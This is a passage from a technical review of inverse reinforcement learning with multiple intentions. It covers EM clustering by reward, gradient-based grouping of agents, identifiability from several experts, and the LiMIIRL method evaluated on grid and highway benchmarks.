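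The three copies would do little harm to the averaging step, since copies of the same reward share its probability, but they complicate the claim that the grouping succeeded. The researchers matched the clusters to the two experts by hand, knowing what the experts were supposed to be doing. With real demonstrators, someone would have to decide whether two similar clusters were copies or slightly different intentions. The grid was also an easy case, because its features included the one thing the experts disagreed about. Mone and colleagues note that the performance of EM methods depends heavily on how well the researcher chooses features.

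### The highway simulator

The second test used a simulated three-lane highway with an off-road lane on each side. The driver could steer left, steer right or stay in lane, and the features covered speed, collisions and driving off-road. One person imitated four styles of driving, for between ten seconds and two minutes at a time:

| Style | Other cars | Off-road lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Avoids them | Avoids them |
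| Student | Avoids them | Doesn't mind them |
| Demolition | Hits every one | Avoids them |
| Nasty | Hits every one | Doesn't mind them |

The algorithm clustered these trajectories with K set to 6. The researchers then gave it a new drive in the Student style. It averaged the group rewards and computed a policy, which the researchers scored by the Student's reward. They compared this policy with one learned from all the drives pooled together, including the new one, and one learned from the new drive alone. The EM policy did better than both, and Babeş-Vroman and colleagues concluded that "mixing data from multiple experts is undesirable."

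Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives figures for a similar experiment with three 60-step trajectories per style and K set to 5. Over ten runs, the expected value difference was 0.32 for EM with maximum likelihood IRL, compared with 1.45 for pooling. This is good evidence that pooling can badly damage a policy, but the choice of styles made pooling especially likely to fail. Two styles avoid collisions and two seek them out, so pooling the data largely cancels the preference for avoiding collisions, which matters most to the Student.

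EM also had two advantages over the pooled learner in this comparison, because it kept the styles apart and used the new drive to identify which style applied. The pooled learner received the same drive, but only as a small addition to a large mixture. Comparing EM with learning from the new drive alone is therefore the better test of whether the earlier data helped, and EM performed better in that comparison too in 2011.

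It is less clear how far the result extends to ordinary drivers. One person acting out four contrasting styles probably produces more distinct groups than four people with slightly different priorities would. The same person supplied the earlier drives and the test drive, and the experiment scored only the Student style. The score measures the policy, so it does not show whether the clusters matched the four styles or the inferred rewards were accurate.

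Vroman also tried EM with six other algorithms in place of maximum likelihood IRL. With maximum causal entropy IRL, the loss was 0.44, but with four of the others it was between 1.50 and 1.78, which is worse than pooling. Three of those four gave nearly the same poor result in every run, so unlucky starting points probably don't explain it. Grouping by reward helped only when the algorithm used with EM suited the task.

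### How early mistakes persist

Reward-first grouping alternates between fitting each group's reward to its current trips and using those rewards to reassign the trips. If a group starts with a mixture of careful and hurried trips, refitting gives it a compromise reward that explains both kinds fairly well. The hurried trips will move only if another group's reward explains them better, which is unlikely unless that group already contains some hurried trips.

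Suppose three equal groups of commuters take the dry route on 90%, 70% and 10% of trips, and each trajectory records 100 trips. If EM starts with one cluster at 80% and two near 10%, the 80% cluster takes in both the 90% and 70% groups, and the other two clusters share the 10% group. The probability that a typical commuter from the 70% group belongs to either of the clusters near 10% is then far below one in a trillion. Neither cluster gets enough of those commuters to move, so EM converges with the 90% and 70% groups sharing a weight of 1.39, although their true weights are 2.20 and 0.85. Longer trajectories make this early mistake harder to undo, even though they usually make groups easier to tell apart.

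Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, prove that EM can get stuck in the same way on mixtures of bell curves, even with unlimited data and well-separated groups of equal size. With random starting points, the probability of a bad result approaches 1 as the number of groups grows. The proof needs at least three groups, and they report that experiments with two have not shown the problem. Their theorem does not cover reward functions, but it suggests that the puddle grid was a favourable test because it had only two experts.

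Choi and Kim found much worse results in 2012 when they tested the EM method on their own highway simulator. They used three driving styles, with three 40-step trajectories each, and repeated the experiment on ten sets of data:

| Method | Average number of clusters found | Average value lost |
|---|---|---|
| EM with K = 3, the true number | 2.2 | 4.53 |
| EM with K = 6 | 3.1 | 0.89 |
| Each trajectory fitted alone | – | 0.52 |

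With the correct K, EM often merged styles and lost almost nine times as much value as fitting each trajectory separately. Choi and Kim attribute this to EM converging to a poor solution. They used a different IRL algorithm for the separate fits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grouping. In their grid experiment, EM did better than separate fits once there were enough trajectories per demonstrator.

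Spare clusters reduced the damage on the highway, probably because each style was then more likely to start with a cluster nearby. Jin and colleagues describe an earlier version of EM that starts with too many centres and then removes the extras. Setting K to 5 in the puddle grid may have helped for the same reason, although the researcher must then decide which clusters are real.

Another common remedy is to run EM from many random starting points and keep the solution that makes the data most probable. Choi and Kim restarted EM 100 times on recordings of four people playing a *Mario Bros* game, with a different IRL algorithm inside the loop. With K set to 4, EM still grouped one trajectory from a player who collected coins and avoided killing enemies with two from a player who did the reverse. Restarts also help only if the most probable solution has the best rewards, and Snoswell and colleagues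 found that it may not.

Algorithms that sort trajectories by behaviour can get stuck in bad groupings too, but the similarity between two trajectories stays fixed while the algorithm runs, so a badly fitted reward cannot distort it.

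## Different routes with the same purpose: grouping agents by reward

A fixed measure of similarity between trajectories is unaffected by badly fitted rewards, but it can separate people who want the same thing. Two walkers who both dislike puddles may walk around the same puddle on opposite sides. In *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020) distinguish clustering by intent, which groups agents that share a goal, from clustering by behaviour, which groups agents that act alike. The two methods can produce different groups because several policies can be optimal for the same reward. Grouping by intent also gives IRL more demonstrations for each reward.

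The method groups agents rather than anonymous trajectories. The algorithm is given the number of rewards and the agent that produced each trajectory, but not which agents share a reward. Knowing the agent is a considerable advantage, like having each commuter's full trip record instead of a pile of single trips. But the method assumes that each agent has one intention throughout. If a driver is careful on Monday and hurried on Tuesday, both trips go into the same fit, which causes the same problems as pooling trips from drivers with different intentions.

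### Inferring a reward from recordings alone

The 2011 EM method repeatedly computes how an agent would behave under each candidate reward, which requires a model of the environment. Ramponi and colleagues wanted a method that needs only recorded behaviour, for cases such as road traffic where trying out policies would be dangerous.

The method begins with behavioural cloning. The researcher picks a family of policies with adjustable parameters, such as a small neural network, and the algorithm finds the parameter values that make the agent's recorded actions most probable. The resulting policy imitates the agent but does not identify its reward.

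Next, the algorithm estimates how the agent's expected feature totals would change if each policy parameter changed slightly. It needs no new experiments because the agent's choices vary between trajectories. If trajectories in which the agent happened to drive a little faster tended to be less safe, raising the speed parameter lowers expected safety. The estimates form a table of slopes, J, with a row for each policy parameter and a column for each feature.

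An agent that already acts optimally cannot gain from any small change, so the slopes, weighted by the reward weights θ, must cancel:

Jθ = 0

Suppose a driver's policy has one parameter, speed, and the reward has two features, time saved and safety. A small increase in speed raises time saved at a rate of 2 and lowers safety at a rate of 6. The driver's speed is then optimal only if the reward weights satisfy 2θ_time − 6θ_safety = 0. The method also requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, which fixes their scale, so they are 0.75 for time and 0.25 for safety.

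The condition is necessary for optimality but not sufficient, because the slopes also cancel at the worst possible speed.

With real data the slopes are estimates, and usually no weights make them cancel exactly. An earlier version of the method chose the weights that left the smallest remainder. Ramponi and colleagues instead treat the estimated slopes as the true ones plus Gaussian noise, and choose the weights that require the most probable correction. This allows larger corrections to poorly measured slopes than to well measured ones. With a single policy parameter, a remainder of z standard errors lowers the log-probability of the data by z²/2. The data are therefore about 90 times as probable under a reward that leaves no remainder as under one that leaves a remainder of three standard errors.

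This treatment of noise produced more accurate weights than the earlier version in a test with one agent whose actions were much noisier in one direction than the other. In another test, with an agent moving continuously through a grid, about 30 trajectories were enough to recover the true weights almost exactly.

Ramponi and colleagues also prove a limit on the average error of the inferred weights:

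average error ≤ √(16dq‖Σ‖ / (s²n))

Here n is the number of trajectories, d the number of policy parameters, q the number of features and ‖Σ‖ the size of the noise in the slopes. The quantity s measures how clearly the true slopes single out one set of weights. Because n is under a square root, halving the bound takes four times as many trajectories. Halving s also quadruples the number needed. If s is zero, other weights fit equally well, and more trajectories of the same kind cannot help.

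The proof assumes that the true weights are unique, that the size of the noise is known and that the estimated slopes are right on average. A poor clone could break the last assumption. The proof also covers only a single reward. If the algorithm puts an agent in the wrong group, collecting more of that agent's trajectories only makes the wrong weights more precise.

Ramponi and colleagues group the agents with EM, using the probability of each agent's data in place of the probability of a trajectory. When EM refits a group's weights, agents with more trajectories have more influence. The clones and slopes stay fixed while EM runs, so the algorithm never has to work out a new policy during that time.

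### Two ways round a puddle

The main test of the grouping is a new version of the puddle grid. Agents in one group head for the goal and ignore the puddles. The other group has three agents that avoid the puddles. One always goes up first, one always goes down first, and one chooses between the two at random, then all three follow the border to the goal. These three agents share a reward in which puddles count ten times as heavily as other squares.

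With K set to 2 and between 5 and 100 trajectories per agent, the method grouped the agents more accurately than EM with maximum likelihood IRL. It took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, while EM took 61 to 93. EM was at some disadvantage because the agents moved continuously and the researchers had to convert their movements into a fixed set of actions for it.

More importantly, the algorithm recovered the true weights when it used both the agent that always starts by going up and the one that starts by going down, but not when it used only the first.

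The driving example shows how this can happen. Suppose scenery is a third feature and the first driver's speed has no effect on it. That driver's behaviour still shows only that θ_time = 3θ_safety, so the weight on scenery could be anything. A second driver chooses how often to take a coastal detour, which takes 1 more unit of time and adds 3 of scenery, and this choice shows that θ_time = 3θ_scenery. Neither driver's data determine all three weights, but if the two share a reward, the weights must be 0.6 for time, 0.2 for safety and 0.2 for scenery.

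Behaviour-first grouping could easily separate these drivers, or the agents that go up from those that go down, splitting data that together identify the reward. Mone and colleagues criticize reward-first methods for judging similarity by how well a reward explains each trajectory instead of by how the behaviours relate. But that criterion lets the algorithm ignore which side an agent takes in the puddle grid. A robot arm that can reach one target with its elbow in either of two positions poses the same problem for behaviour-first grouping.

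Fitting a reward to each behavioural group and then merging groups with matching rewards would not reliably reunite agents that have the same purpose. If neither group's data are enough to determine its reward weights, the fitted weights may differ even when the purpose is the same.

Grouping by reward carries the opposite risk, because data incomplete enough to need combining may not show whether they belong together. Suppose the first driver's true weights for time, safety and scenery are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and the second driver's are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The first cares most about scenery and the second about safety. Yet their behaviour satisfies the same two equations as before, so the combined weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 fit both drivers' behaviour perfectly, even though neither driver has those weights.

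The distinction between intent and behaviour also depends on the features. The puddle grid has no feature for height, so the reward cannot include a preference for the upper side. With such a feature, the agent that always goes up might have seemed to value being high up. In a simulation, the researchers know that this is an arbitrary habit. But a person who always takes the same one of two equally short paths may do so out of habit or real preference, and the choice of features partly determines in advance which it will appear to be.

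### Fourteen Twitter accounts

Ramponi and colleagues then applied the method to 14 Twitter accounts, asking why their users retweet some posts and not others. Between November 2018 and January 2019 they collected 468,304 tweets from the 5,745 accounts that these users followed. For each tweet a user sees, the model offers two actions, to retweet it or not. The reward features are the popularity of a retweeted post, the number of retweets among the last ten tweets seen, and a measure of the time since the last retweet. With K set to 3, the algorithm found these groups:

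| Group | Accounts | Weight on popularity | Weight on number of retweets | Weight on retweet timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The researchers describe group 1 as ordinary users who often retweet popular posts, and group 2 as people who rarely use the site and do not want to retweet often. Group 3 tends to retweet everything popular. The researchers found that its members were a bot, a company and two human resources managers.

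Nobody knows the true rewards, so the groups can only be judged by whether they seem plausible. The best evidence is that the algorithm put all four commercial accounts in the same group without any information about account type. If the other ten accounts were all personal, random groups of these sizes would do this only 1.7% of the time, but Ramponi and colleagues do not report whether they were. Commercial accounts may also behave alike, in which case grouping by behaviour would have put them together too.

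The weights are harder to interpret. They cannot be negative, so a feature has to push every group in the same direction. But the researchers describe group 1, which has a weight of 0.44 on timing, as retweeting frequently, and group 2, which has an even larger weight, as reluctant to retweet. In their formula, the timing feature grows with the gap between retweets, so a positive weight should reward waiting, which fits the description of group 2 but not group 1.

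The data also don't record which tweets the users saw. The researchers assumed that a user sees each tweet from a followed account with probability 0.01 and simulated the rest. Some recorded decisions not to retweet may therefore concern tweets the user never saw. Predicting later retweets, or asking the users what they were trying to do, would have tested the weights more directly.

### When several experts determine one reward

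Several agents can also narrow down a shared reward because they act in different environments. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly when this is enough. They assume that each expert follows a known environment's optimal policy in a version of the Boltzmann model, and that unlimited data reveal that policy π exactly. From one expert, the reward can be anything of the form

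r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′)v(s′)

where λ sets how random the choices are, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and v is any function of the state. There is one free number for each state, and choosing different numbers amounts to potential shaping.

A second expert with the same reward gives a second formula of this kind, with its own free number for each state. Both formulas must produce the same r, so setting them equal for every state and action gives a system of linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward changes no behaviour. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward is determined up to that constant exactly when the system's matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that 2|S| − 1 of the equations are independent. A researcher can check this before collecting any demonstrations, because the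 matrix depends only on the environments and discount factors.

A change of environment helps because the shaping term depends on where each action leads, so an adjustment that leaves behaviour unchanged in one environment will usually change it in another. A different discount factor can have the same effect, so a patient and an impatient expert in the same environment can together determine the reward if the available actions differ enough in where they lead.

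In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required. Two experts were also enough on a 100-square grid when their moves went astray at different rates or when only their discount factors differed.

However, no number of experts is enough to identify the full reward if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including what the agent does. For example, a walker may enjoy sunshine, but no action affects the weather, so adding a reward for sunny days changes no decision. Behaviour cannot reveal that reward, even if other walkers live in different climates. The same applies to share prices in a model of a small investor.

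Restricting the reward to a few features can remove the ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. With 400 states, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and new investment), two experts were enough to determine it exactly.

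A researcher who only wants to predict behaviour in a new environment may not need the exact reward. The earlier experts are enough if an expert in the new environment would add no information about the reward to what they already provide. In a grid example with changing wind that the agent cannot influence, observing four experts under different wind patterns was not enough to determine the reward, but the inferred reward still produced the optimal policy under a new wind pattern.

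This theory does not explain the result in the puddle grid, where the agents shared an environment. In Rolland and colleagues' model, each reward has only one optimal policy, so two experts with the same reward, environment and discount factor would behave identically. One could not always go up while the other always went down. Different environments and different habits are separate reasons why combining agents can help.

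Unlike the equations for the two drivers, these can also reveal a bad grouping. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 equations for 200 unknowns. If two experts with different rewards were grouped together, their equations would usually contradict each other, leaving the system with no solution. With limited data, the researcher would have to tell such contradictions apart from noise.

If researchers can alter the environment, they can choose where to watch the expert. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robotics laboratory that can change an object's weight or friction more cheaply than it can pay a skilled operator for another demonstration. The paper's algorithm first tries each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests a demonstration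 in the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods.

Once the rough estimate is good enough, the loss from acting on the inferred reward falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. Ramponi and colleagues' bound falls more slowly, at 1/√n, but it applies to a different quantity. Near the true weights, the loss is proportional to the square of the error in the weights.

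### Experts who make mistakes

People who share a purpose may also act differently because they know different things. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold for a suboptimal expert, with an added error proportional to the suboptimality. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that adding suboptimal experts to an optimal one can greatly reduce the number of rewards that fit, if the researcher knows roughly how suboptimal each one is.

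Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, remove the need for an optimal expert. The researcher states an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses through mistakes. The algorithm keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's loss stays within their limit. A new demonstrator narrows this set exactly when at least one remaining reward function implies a loss above that person's limit.

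The test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew only one. With a single demonstrator, the optimal policy lost 0.389 on average when scored by the inferred reward, so that reward was far from making the policy optimal. With all 20 demonstrators, the average loss fell to 0.043. A maximum entropy method that pooled the same demonstrations improved only from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gave high rewards to whatever the demonstrators did most often, including their shared mistakes.

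An algorithm that clusters by behaviour first might well split these 20 demonstrators into several groups, because each takes a different shortcut. The reward learned for each group would then reflect only the shortcuts its members knew.

Kim and colleagues' method relies on the stated limits, which they acknowledge may be unknown in practice. It also assumes that all the demonstrators share a purpose, and it may give no warning when they don't. For example, a constant reward is consistent with any set of demonstrators. If the group includes someone with a different purpose, the algorithm can rule out the true reward, keep others, and still return an answer.

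## Grouping by trajectory features first: a simulated grid and Porto taxi drivers

Grouping trajectories by behaviour can separate people who share a purpose, and grouping them by reward can give a bad solution if EM starts from a poor initial guess. LiMIIRL (Lightweight Multiple-Intent IRL) first groups trajectories by behaviour to find a starting point for EM, which then regroups them by reward. Snoswell and colleagues designed it because EM often settled on rewards that fitted the demonstrations well but were wrong.

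### From feature totals to a starting point

LiMIIRL first reduces each trajectory to its discounted feature totals:

f(τ) = φ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γφ(s₂, a₂, s₃) + γ²φ(s₃, a₃, s₄) + …

For a walk across water, dirt and grass, f is roughly the number of squares of each kind. K-means sorts these lists of totals into K clusters by assigning each trajectory to the nearest of K centres, moving each centre to the average of its trajectories, and repeating until the assignments stop changing. Each cluster's share of the trajectories becomes that group's starting size ρ.

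The researcher can get the starting rewards in two ways. The *fitted* start runs ordinary IRL on each cluster. The *mean* start skips IRL and uses the cluster's average feature totals as the reward weights, on the assumption that people who like grass will cross a lot of it. Snoswell and colleagues recommend first subtracting the average totals over all trajectories. For example, the average walk might cross two squares each of grass, water and dirt. If one cluster's walks average four squares of grass and one each of water and dirt, its starting weights are +2 for grass and −1 each for water and dirt.

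Feature totals are a natural choice because, in the maximum entropy model, they contain everything a trajectory reveals about which reward produced it. The probability of a trajectory under one reward, divided by its probability under another, is

p(τ | θ₁) / p(τ | θ₂) = constant × exp((θ₁ − θ₂) · f(τ))

and the constant is the same for every trajectory. Two walkers who pass a puddle on opposite sides therefore look identical to k-means, unless some feature records the side. This removes one of the main objections to grouping by behaviour.

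However, k-means splits trips by the largest differences in their totals, which may have nothing to do with intention. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of 5 km and 20 km trips, in which hurried drivers cover 70% of the distance on fast roads and careful drivers 30%. A short hurried trip has 3.5 km of fast road and 1.5 km of slow road, while a long one has 14 km and 6 km. With K set to 2, the best k-means solution puts all the short trips in one cluster and the long ones in the other, so both clusters mix the two intentions equally. Dividing each trip's totals by its length would solve the problem in this example.

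After k-means, EM refits the rewards in every round. Each refit requires the average feature totals that the current weights predict over all possible trajectories. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the published algorithms only approximate these averages, and gave an algorithm that computes them exactly. It splits each possible trajectory into the part before a given step, the step itself and the part after. Many trajectories share the same beginnings and endings, so the algorithm can sum their probabilities once and reuse the results. In their experiments, the exact algorithm produced better rewards than the approximate ones.

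### What the theorem guarantees

Snoswell and colleagues prove that the mean start is good if the intentions are distinct enough and k-means sorts most trajectories correctly. They divide each intention's possible trajectories into typical and atypical ones, and assume that the typical ones lie close together in feature space.

The key condition is that when the feature totals of any typical trajectory are used as reward weights, every typical trajectory in its group must score at least d more than any trajectory outside the group. In the maximum entropy model, a lead of d makes a trajectory e^d times as probable, or about 20 times for d = 3, if the environment's randomness favours neither trajectory. An atypical trajectory need not meet this condition, but under its weights the group's typical trajectories must not fall more than d behind.

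The model gives every possible trajectory some probability under every reward, so strictly speaking, every intention can produce every trajectory and the groups overlap completely. The condition makes more sense if each group contains only the trajectories that its intention produces reasonably often.

Let δ be the largest share of any cluster that is atypical or belongs to another group. Each of these trajectories can pull the cluster's average the wrong way by as much as a typical one pulls it the right way, so the margin under the average weights is at least

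(1 − δ)d − δd = (1 − 2δ)d

If 10% of a cluster is misplaced, at least 80% of the margin remains. If 40% is misplaced, at least 20% remains. Random outsiders weakened the commuters' weights in the same way.

The surviving margin gives a lower limit, β, on the odds that a typical trajectory belongs to its own cluster instead of any particular other one. Its membership in its own cluster after the first EM calculation is then at least β/(β + K − 1). K-means had set that membership to 1, so it falls by at most (K − 1)/(β + K − 1). The other clusters gain whatever this one loses, which doubles the total change. For misplaced trajectories, the proof allows the largest possible change, which is 2. The average change per trajectory is therefore at most

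ε = 2δ + (1 − δ) × 2(K − 1) / (β + K − 1)

With K = 3, δ = 0.1 and β = 50, this is 0.2 + 0.9 × 4/52 = 0.27. Since each shift counts twice, EM's first round moves at most 13% of the memberships.

The odds β grow roughly exponentially with the margin. With three equal groups, very tight clusters and no atypical trajectories, the proof gives β = 50 at a margin of about 4.9, and doubling the margin raises β to about 2,700. But this only lowers the bound from 0.27 to 0.20, because the 10% of misplaced trajectories still contribute 2δ. According to the paper's text, the bound approaches δ as the margin grows, but its formula approaches 2δ. Unequal clusters lower β, since a small cluster starts with lower odds against a large one.

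Snoswell and colleagues call such a start "ε-optimal", which means only that EM is close to a resting point, so the memberships will barely change in the next round. The definition does not involve the true rewards. If all K groups started with the same reward and the same size, every membership would be 1/K and would stay there, so ε would be zero, even though this solution is the same as pooling. EM was also at a resting point when it merged the commuters who took the dry route on 90% of trips with those who took it on 70%.

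Any assurance about the rewards must come from the theorem's assumptions, especially that k-means has already sorted most trajectories correctly. The theorem itself shows that EM will not immediately undo that sorting, but it applies only to the mean start with the maximum entropy model. For the fitted start, Snoswell and colleagues give a geometric argument but no bound.

### Scoring several rewards at once

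Snoswell and colleagues match the inferred rewards to the true ones with the generalized expected value difference (GEVD). For each true reward i and inferred reward j, they calculate the ordinary expected value difference, e_ij. They then choose how much of each true reward to match with each inferred one, written w_ij, to make the total loss as small as possible:

GEVD = minimum of Σ w_ij e_ij

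The amounts matched to each reward must add up to its share of the trajectories. This is a minimum-cost flow problem. One unit flows from a source to the inferred rewards, then to the true rewards, and on to a sink, and the goal is to minimise the total cost. The links from the source and to the sink have zero cost, but each can carry only its reward's share. The links between inferred and true rewards have a cost of e_ij per unit. Standard software solves this quickly, even if K differs from K\*.

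For example, suppose 60% of trips are careful and 40% are hurried, and an algorithm infers two rewards, A and B, with half the trips each. Acting on A loses 1 unit for a careful driver and 9 for a hurried one, while acting on B loses 8 and 2, respectively. The match with the smallest total loss pairs all of A with careful trips and most of B with hurried ones, but a fifth of B, or 10% of all trips, must be paired with careful trips. The total loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.1. It would have been 1.4 if the algorithm had split the trips 60/40, so the measure also penalizes wrong group sizes.

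The researcher can find the pairs that contribute most to the total and see which intention the algorithm has learned incorrectly. But the measure is zero whenever the matched rewards have the same optimal policies, so, like the expected value difference, it misses errors that have no effect in the current environment. Snoswell and colleagues note that the same matching would also work with direct distances between rewards, such as EPIC.

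### Three intentions on a grid

Earlier tests mostly used the two-intention puddle grid, so Snoswell and colleagues built a larger benchmark, ElementWorld. An agent starts in the bottom row of a grid and has to cross irregular lanes of water, dirt and grass to reach the top. Each agent prefers one of the three elements. It receives a reward of −1 for a step on that element and −10 for a step on either of the others. The grid wraps around at the sides, and one action in ten fails and sends the agent in a random direction.

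In the main experiment, the grid was six squares high and had three intentions. The algorithms knew that K was 3 and learned from 100 unlabelled demonstrations. The researchers repeated the experiment on 100 random grids, comparing EM from random starts with both versions of LiMIIRL and with rewards fitted using the true labels. The averages, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Starting point | EM rounds | Seconds | Negative log-likelihood | Clustering error | Reward error (GEVD) |
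|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, fitted rewards | 3.4 ± 1.4 | 33 ± 13 | 19.65 ± 0.64 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 3.70 ± 1.11 |
| K-means, mean features | 5.1 ± 1.1 | 22 ± 7 | 19.76 ± 0.45 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 4.49 ± 0.98 |
| Random | 17.2 ± 4.8 | 137 ± 40 | 20.05 ± 0.71 | 0.13 ± 0.07 | 6.75 ± 2.09 |
| True labels, no EM | – | – | 19.65 ± 0.66 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 3.65 ± 1.27 |

Lower is better in every column. The negative log-likelihood measures how improbable new trajectories are under the model. The clustering error is an information-based measure, similar to the ARI, that also works when an algorithm assigns a trajectory partly to several clusters. It is 0 for a perfect match and about 1 for chance agreement. The error is not zero even with the true labels, because it measures how well the fitted rewards sort 100 new trajectories.

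Clustering first almost halved the reward error, and the fitted start did about as well as the true labels. Its remaining error therefore came almost entirely from fitting the rewards, not from sorting the trajectories. The losses were also modest. Even random starts lost less per trip, on average, than the 9-point difference in reward between one step on a disliked element and one on the preferred element.

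The confidence intervals for reward error overlap slightly (2.59 to 4.81 for the fitted start and 4.66 to 8.84 for random starts), but this doesn't rule out a significant difference. If the runs were independent, the difference of 3.05 would have an interval of roughly 0.7 to 5.4, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The evidence for the mean start is weaker, since the same calculation gives an interval from just below zero to 4.6. The clustering errors are further apart. According to the paper's text, LiMIIRL reduced them by 90%, but a fall from 0.13 to 0.03 is a 77% reduction.

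The clearest result is the time saved. EM needed 80% fewer rounds from the fitted start than from random starts. The mean start needed more rounds than the fitted start but took less time overall, perhaps because it doesn't run IRL at the beginning.

The benchmark suits LiMIIRL well because its features measure exactly what the agents' preferences differ on. Every trip also runs from the bottom of the grid to the top, so differences in trip length are unlikely to dominate the feature totals.

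### Why a good fit can hide a bad reward

Random starts produced nearly twice the reward error of the fitted start, yet the average negative log-likelihoods were 20.05 and 19.65, which differ little compared with their intervals. Snoswell and colleagues conclude that EM can converge to many solutions with almost equal likelihood but rewards of very different quality.

This is a serious problem for real data because calculating the reward error requires the true reward, as *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also points out. Researchers who restart EM many times and keep the run with the highest likelihood may do little better than if they picked a run at random.

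In the commuter example, a large error in the reward has little effect on the likelihood. Someone who takes the dry route on 99% of trips has a weight of 4.60. A weight of 6.91 is 50% larger but predicts nearly the same behaviour, with 99.9% dry trips. Using the wrong weight lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.014 per trip on average, so it takes about 70 trips to make the true weight 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one. But if the council charged a toll worth 5.5 units on the dry route, this commuter would usually take the muddy route, while the wrong weight predicts that they would usually pay the toll.

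*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) similarly argues that a reward that maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrations can miss important differences between states that the demonstrator never had to choose between.

A recent result with a single reward has a different cause. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods that estimated the long-run value of each action with the same weighted error, 0.083, but had reward errors of 18.62 and 4.76. Both methods calculate an action's reward by comparing its value with the value of giving no treatment. One method estimated the no-treatment value much less accurately, and that error carried over into the reward of every other action. The weighted error evidently gave the no-treatment value little weight.

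One response is to search for many rewards that explain the same demonstrations, as Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) do in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*. Their method describes each reward by how probable it makes the demonstrated trajectories compared with random ones that have the same start and length. If the trajectories are long enough, rewards that differ only by shaping get essentially the same description, so the search doesn't waste time testing them separately. With mixed intentions, a researcher could run this search on each cluster and check whether the rewards that fit lead to the same decision. That would reveal uncertainty about the reward, but not errors in the clusters.

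The grid results do not prove that likelihood is useless for choosing between runs. The intervals in the table partly reflect differences between the 100 grids, some of which were presumably harder to predict. A researcher choosing between runs would compare them on the same data, where an average gap of 0.40 per trajectory would add up to 40 over 100 trajectories, a decisive difference. The averages also do not show how often the run with the higher likelihood had the better rewards.

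Likelihood can be a much better guide in other mixtures. For Gaussian mixtures, Jin and colleagues prove that bad local maxima can have a far lower likelihood than the true solution, so a researcher who found both could easily tell them apart. Finding the true solution is difficult, however, because the number of random restarts needed can grow exponentially with the number of groups. A careful starting point helps in both cases, but it matters more on the grid, where the likelihood may not show that EM has converged to a bad solution.

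### Harder versions of the grid

Snoswell and colleagues also raised the chance that an action fails from 0 to 20%, using at least 20 random grids for each setting. More failures make the groups overlap more in feature space, which increasingly violates the theorem's separation assumption. Every method did worse on every measure, but starting from k-means was still generally better than starting at random.

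Snoswell and colleagues also replaced k-means with a Gaussian mixture, which divides each trajectory between clusters, but k-means did better throughout. One might have expected the softer method to do better, especially when the groups overlap, because sorting each trajectory into a single cluster had exaggerated the commuters' preferences. They suggest that k-means misassigned fewer demonstrations. Its rigid sorting also matters less here, because EM divides the doubtful trajectories afterwards. A Gaussian mixture has to estimate each cluster's spread as well as its centre, which may be difficult with so few trajectories.

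The Gaussian mixture was particularly sensitive to groups of unequal size, whereas k-means still performed well. However, the imbalance was moderate. If there were three intentions, as in the main experiment, the most uneven setting would have split the demonstrations into about 51%, 31% and 18%. An intention behind only 2% or 3% of trips would be a much harder test.

As the number of intentions rose from two to six, EM produced worse clusters and rewards from every start, while the results with true labels stayed good. The advantage of k-means over random starts grew, but so did the gap between its results and those with true labels. This fits the finding for bell curves that random starts fail more often as the number of groups increases.

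When Snoswell and colleagues kept three true intentions and varied K from 1 to 5, the clustering error was lowest at K = 3, and the reward error stopped improving there. LiMIIRL helped most when K was correct or too small. The negative log-likelihood generally rose with K, so choosing the model that best predicted new trajectories would have favoured too few clusters. The researchers suggest cross-validation and the Bayesian information criterion for choosing K in practice, although both rely on likelihood.

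The results also depend on the IRL method inside the loop. Starting from k-means clusters consistently helped with maximum likelihood IRL, the method from the 2011 experiments. The researchers also tested the gradient-based method of Ramponi and colleagues, which groups agents instead of single trajectories, so they clustered each agent's average features. They found no gain in clustering or likelihood, and only a small, statistically insignificant saving in time. That test used a simple continuous puddle environment with two intentions, and the algorithm was given the agent that produced each trajectory. Both conditions make the grouping easier, so a better start has less room to help.

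### Taxi drivers in Porto

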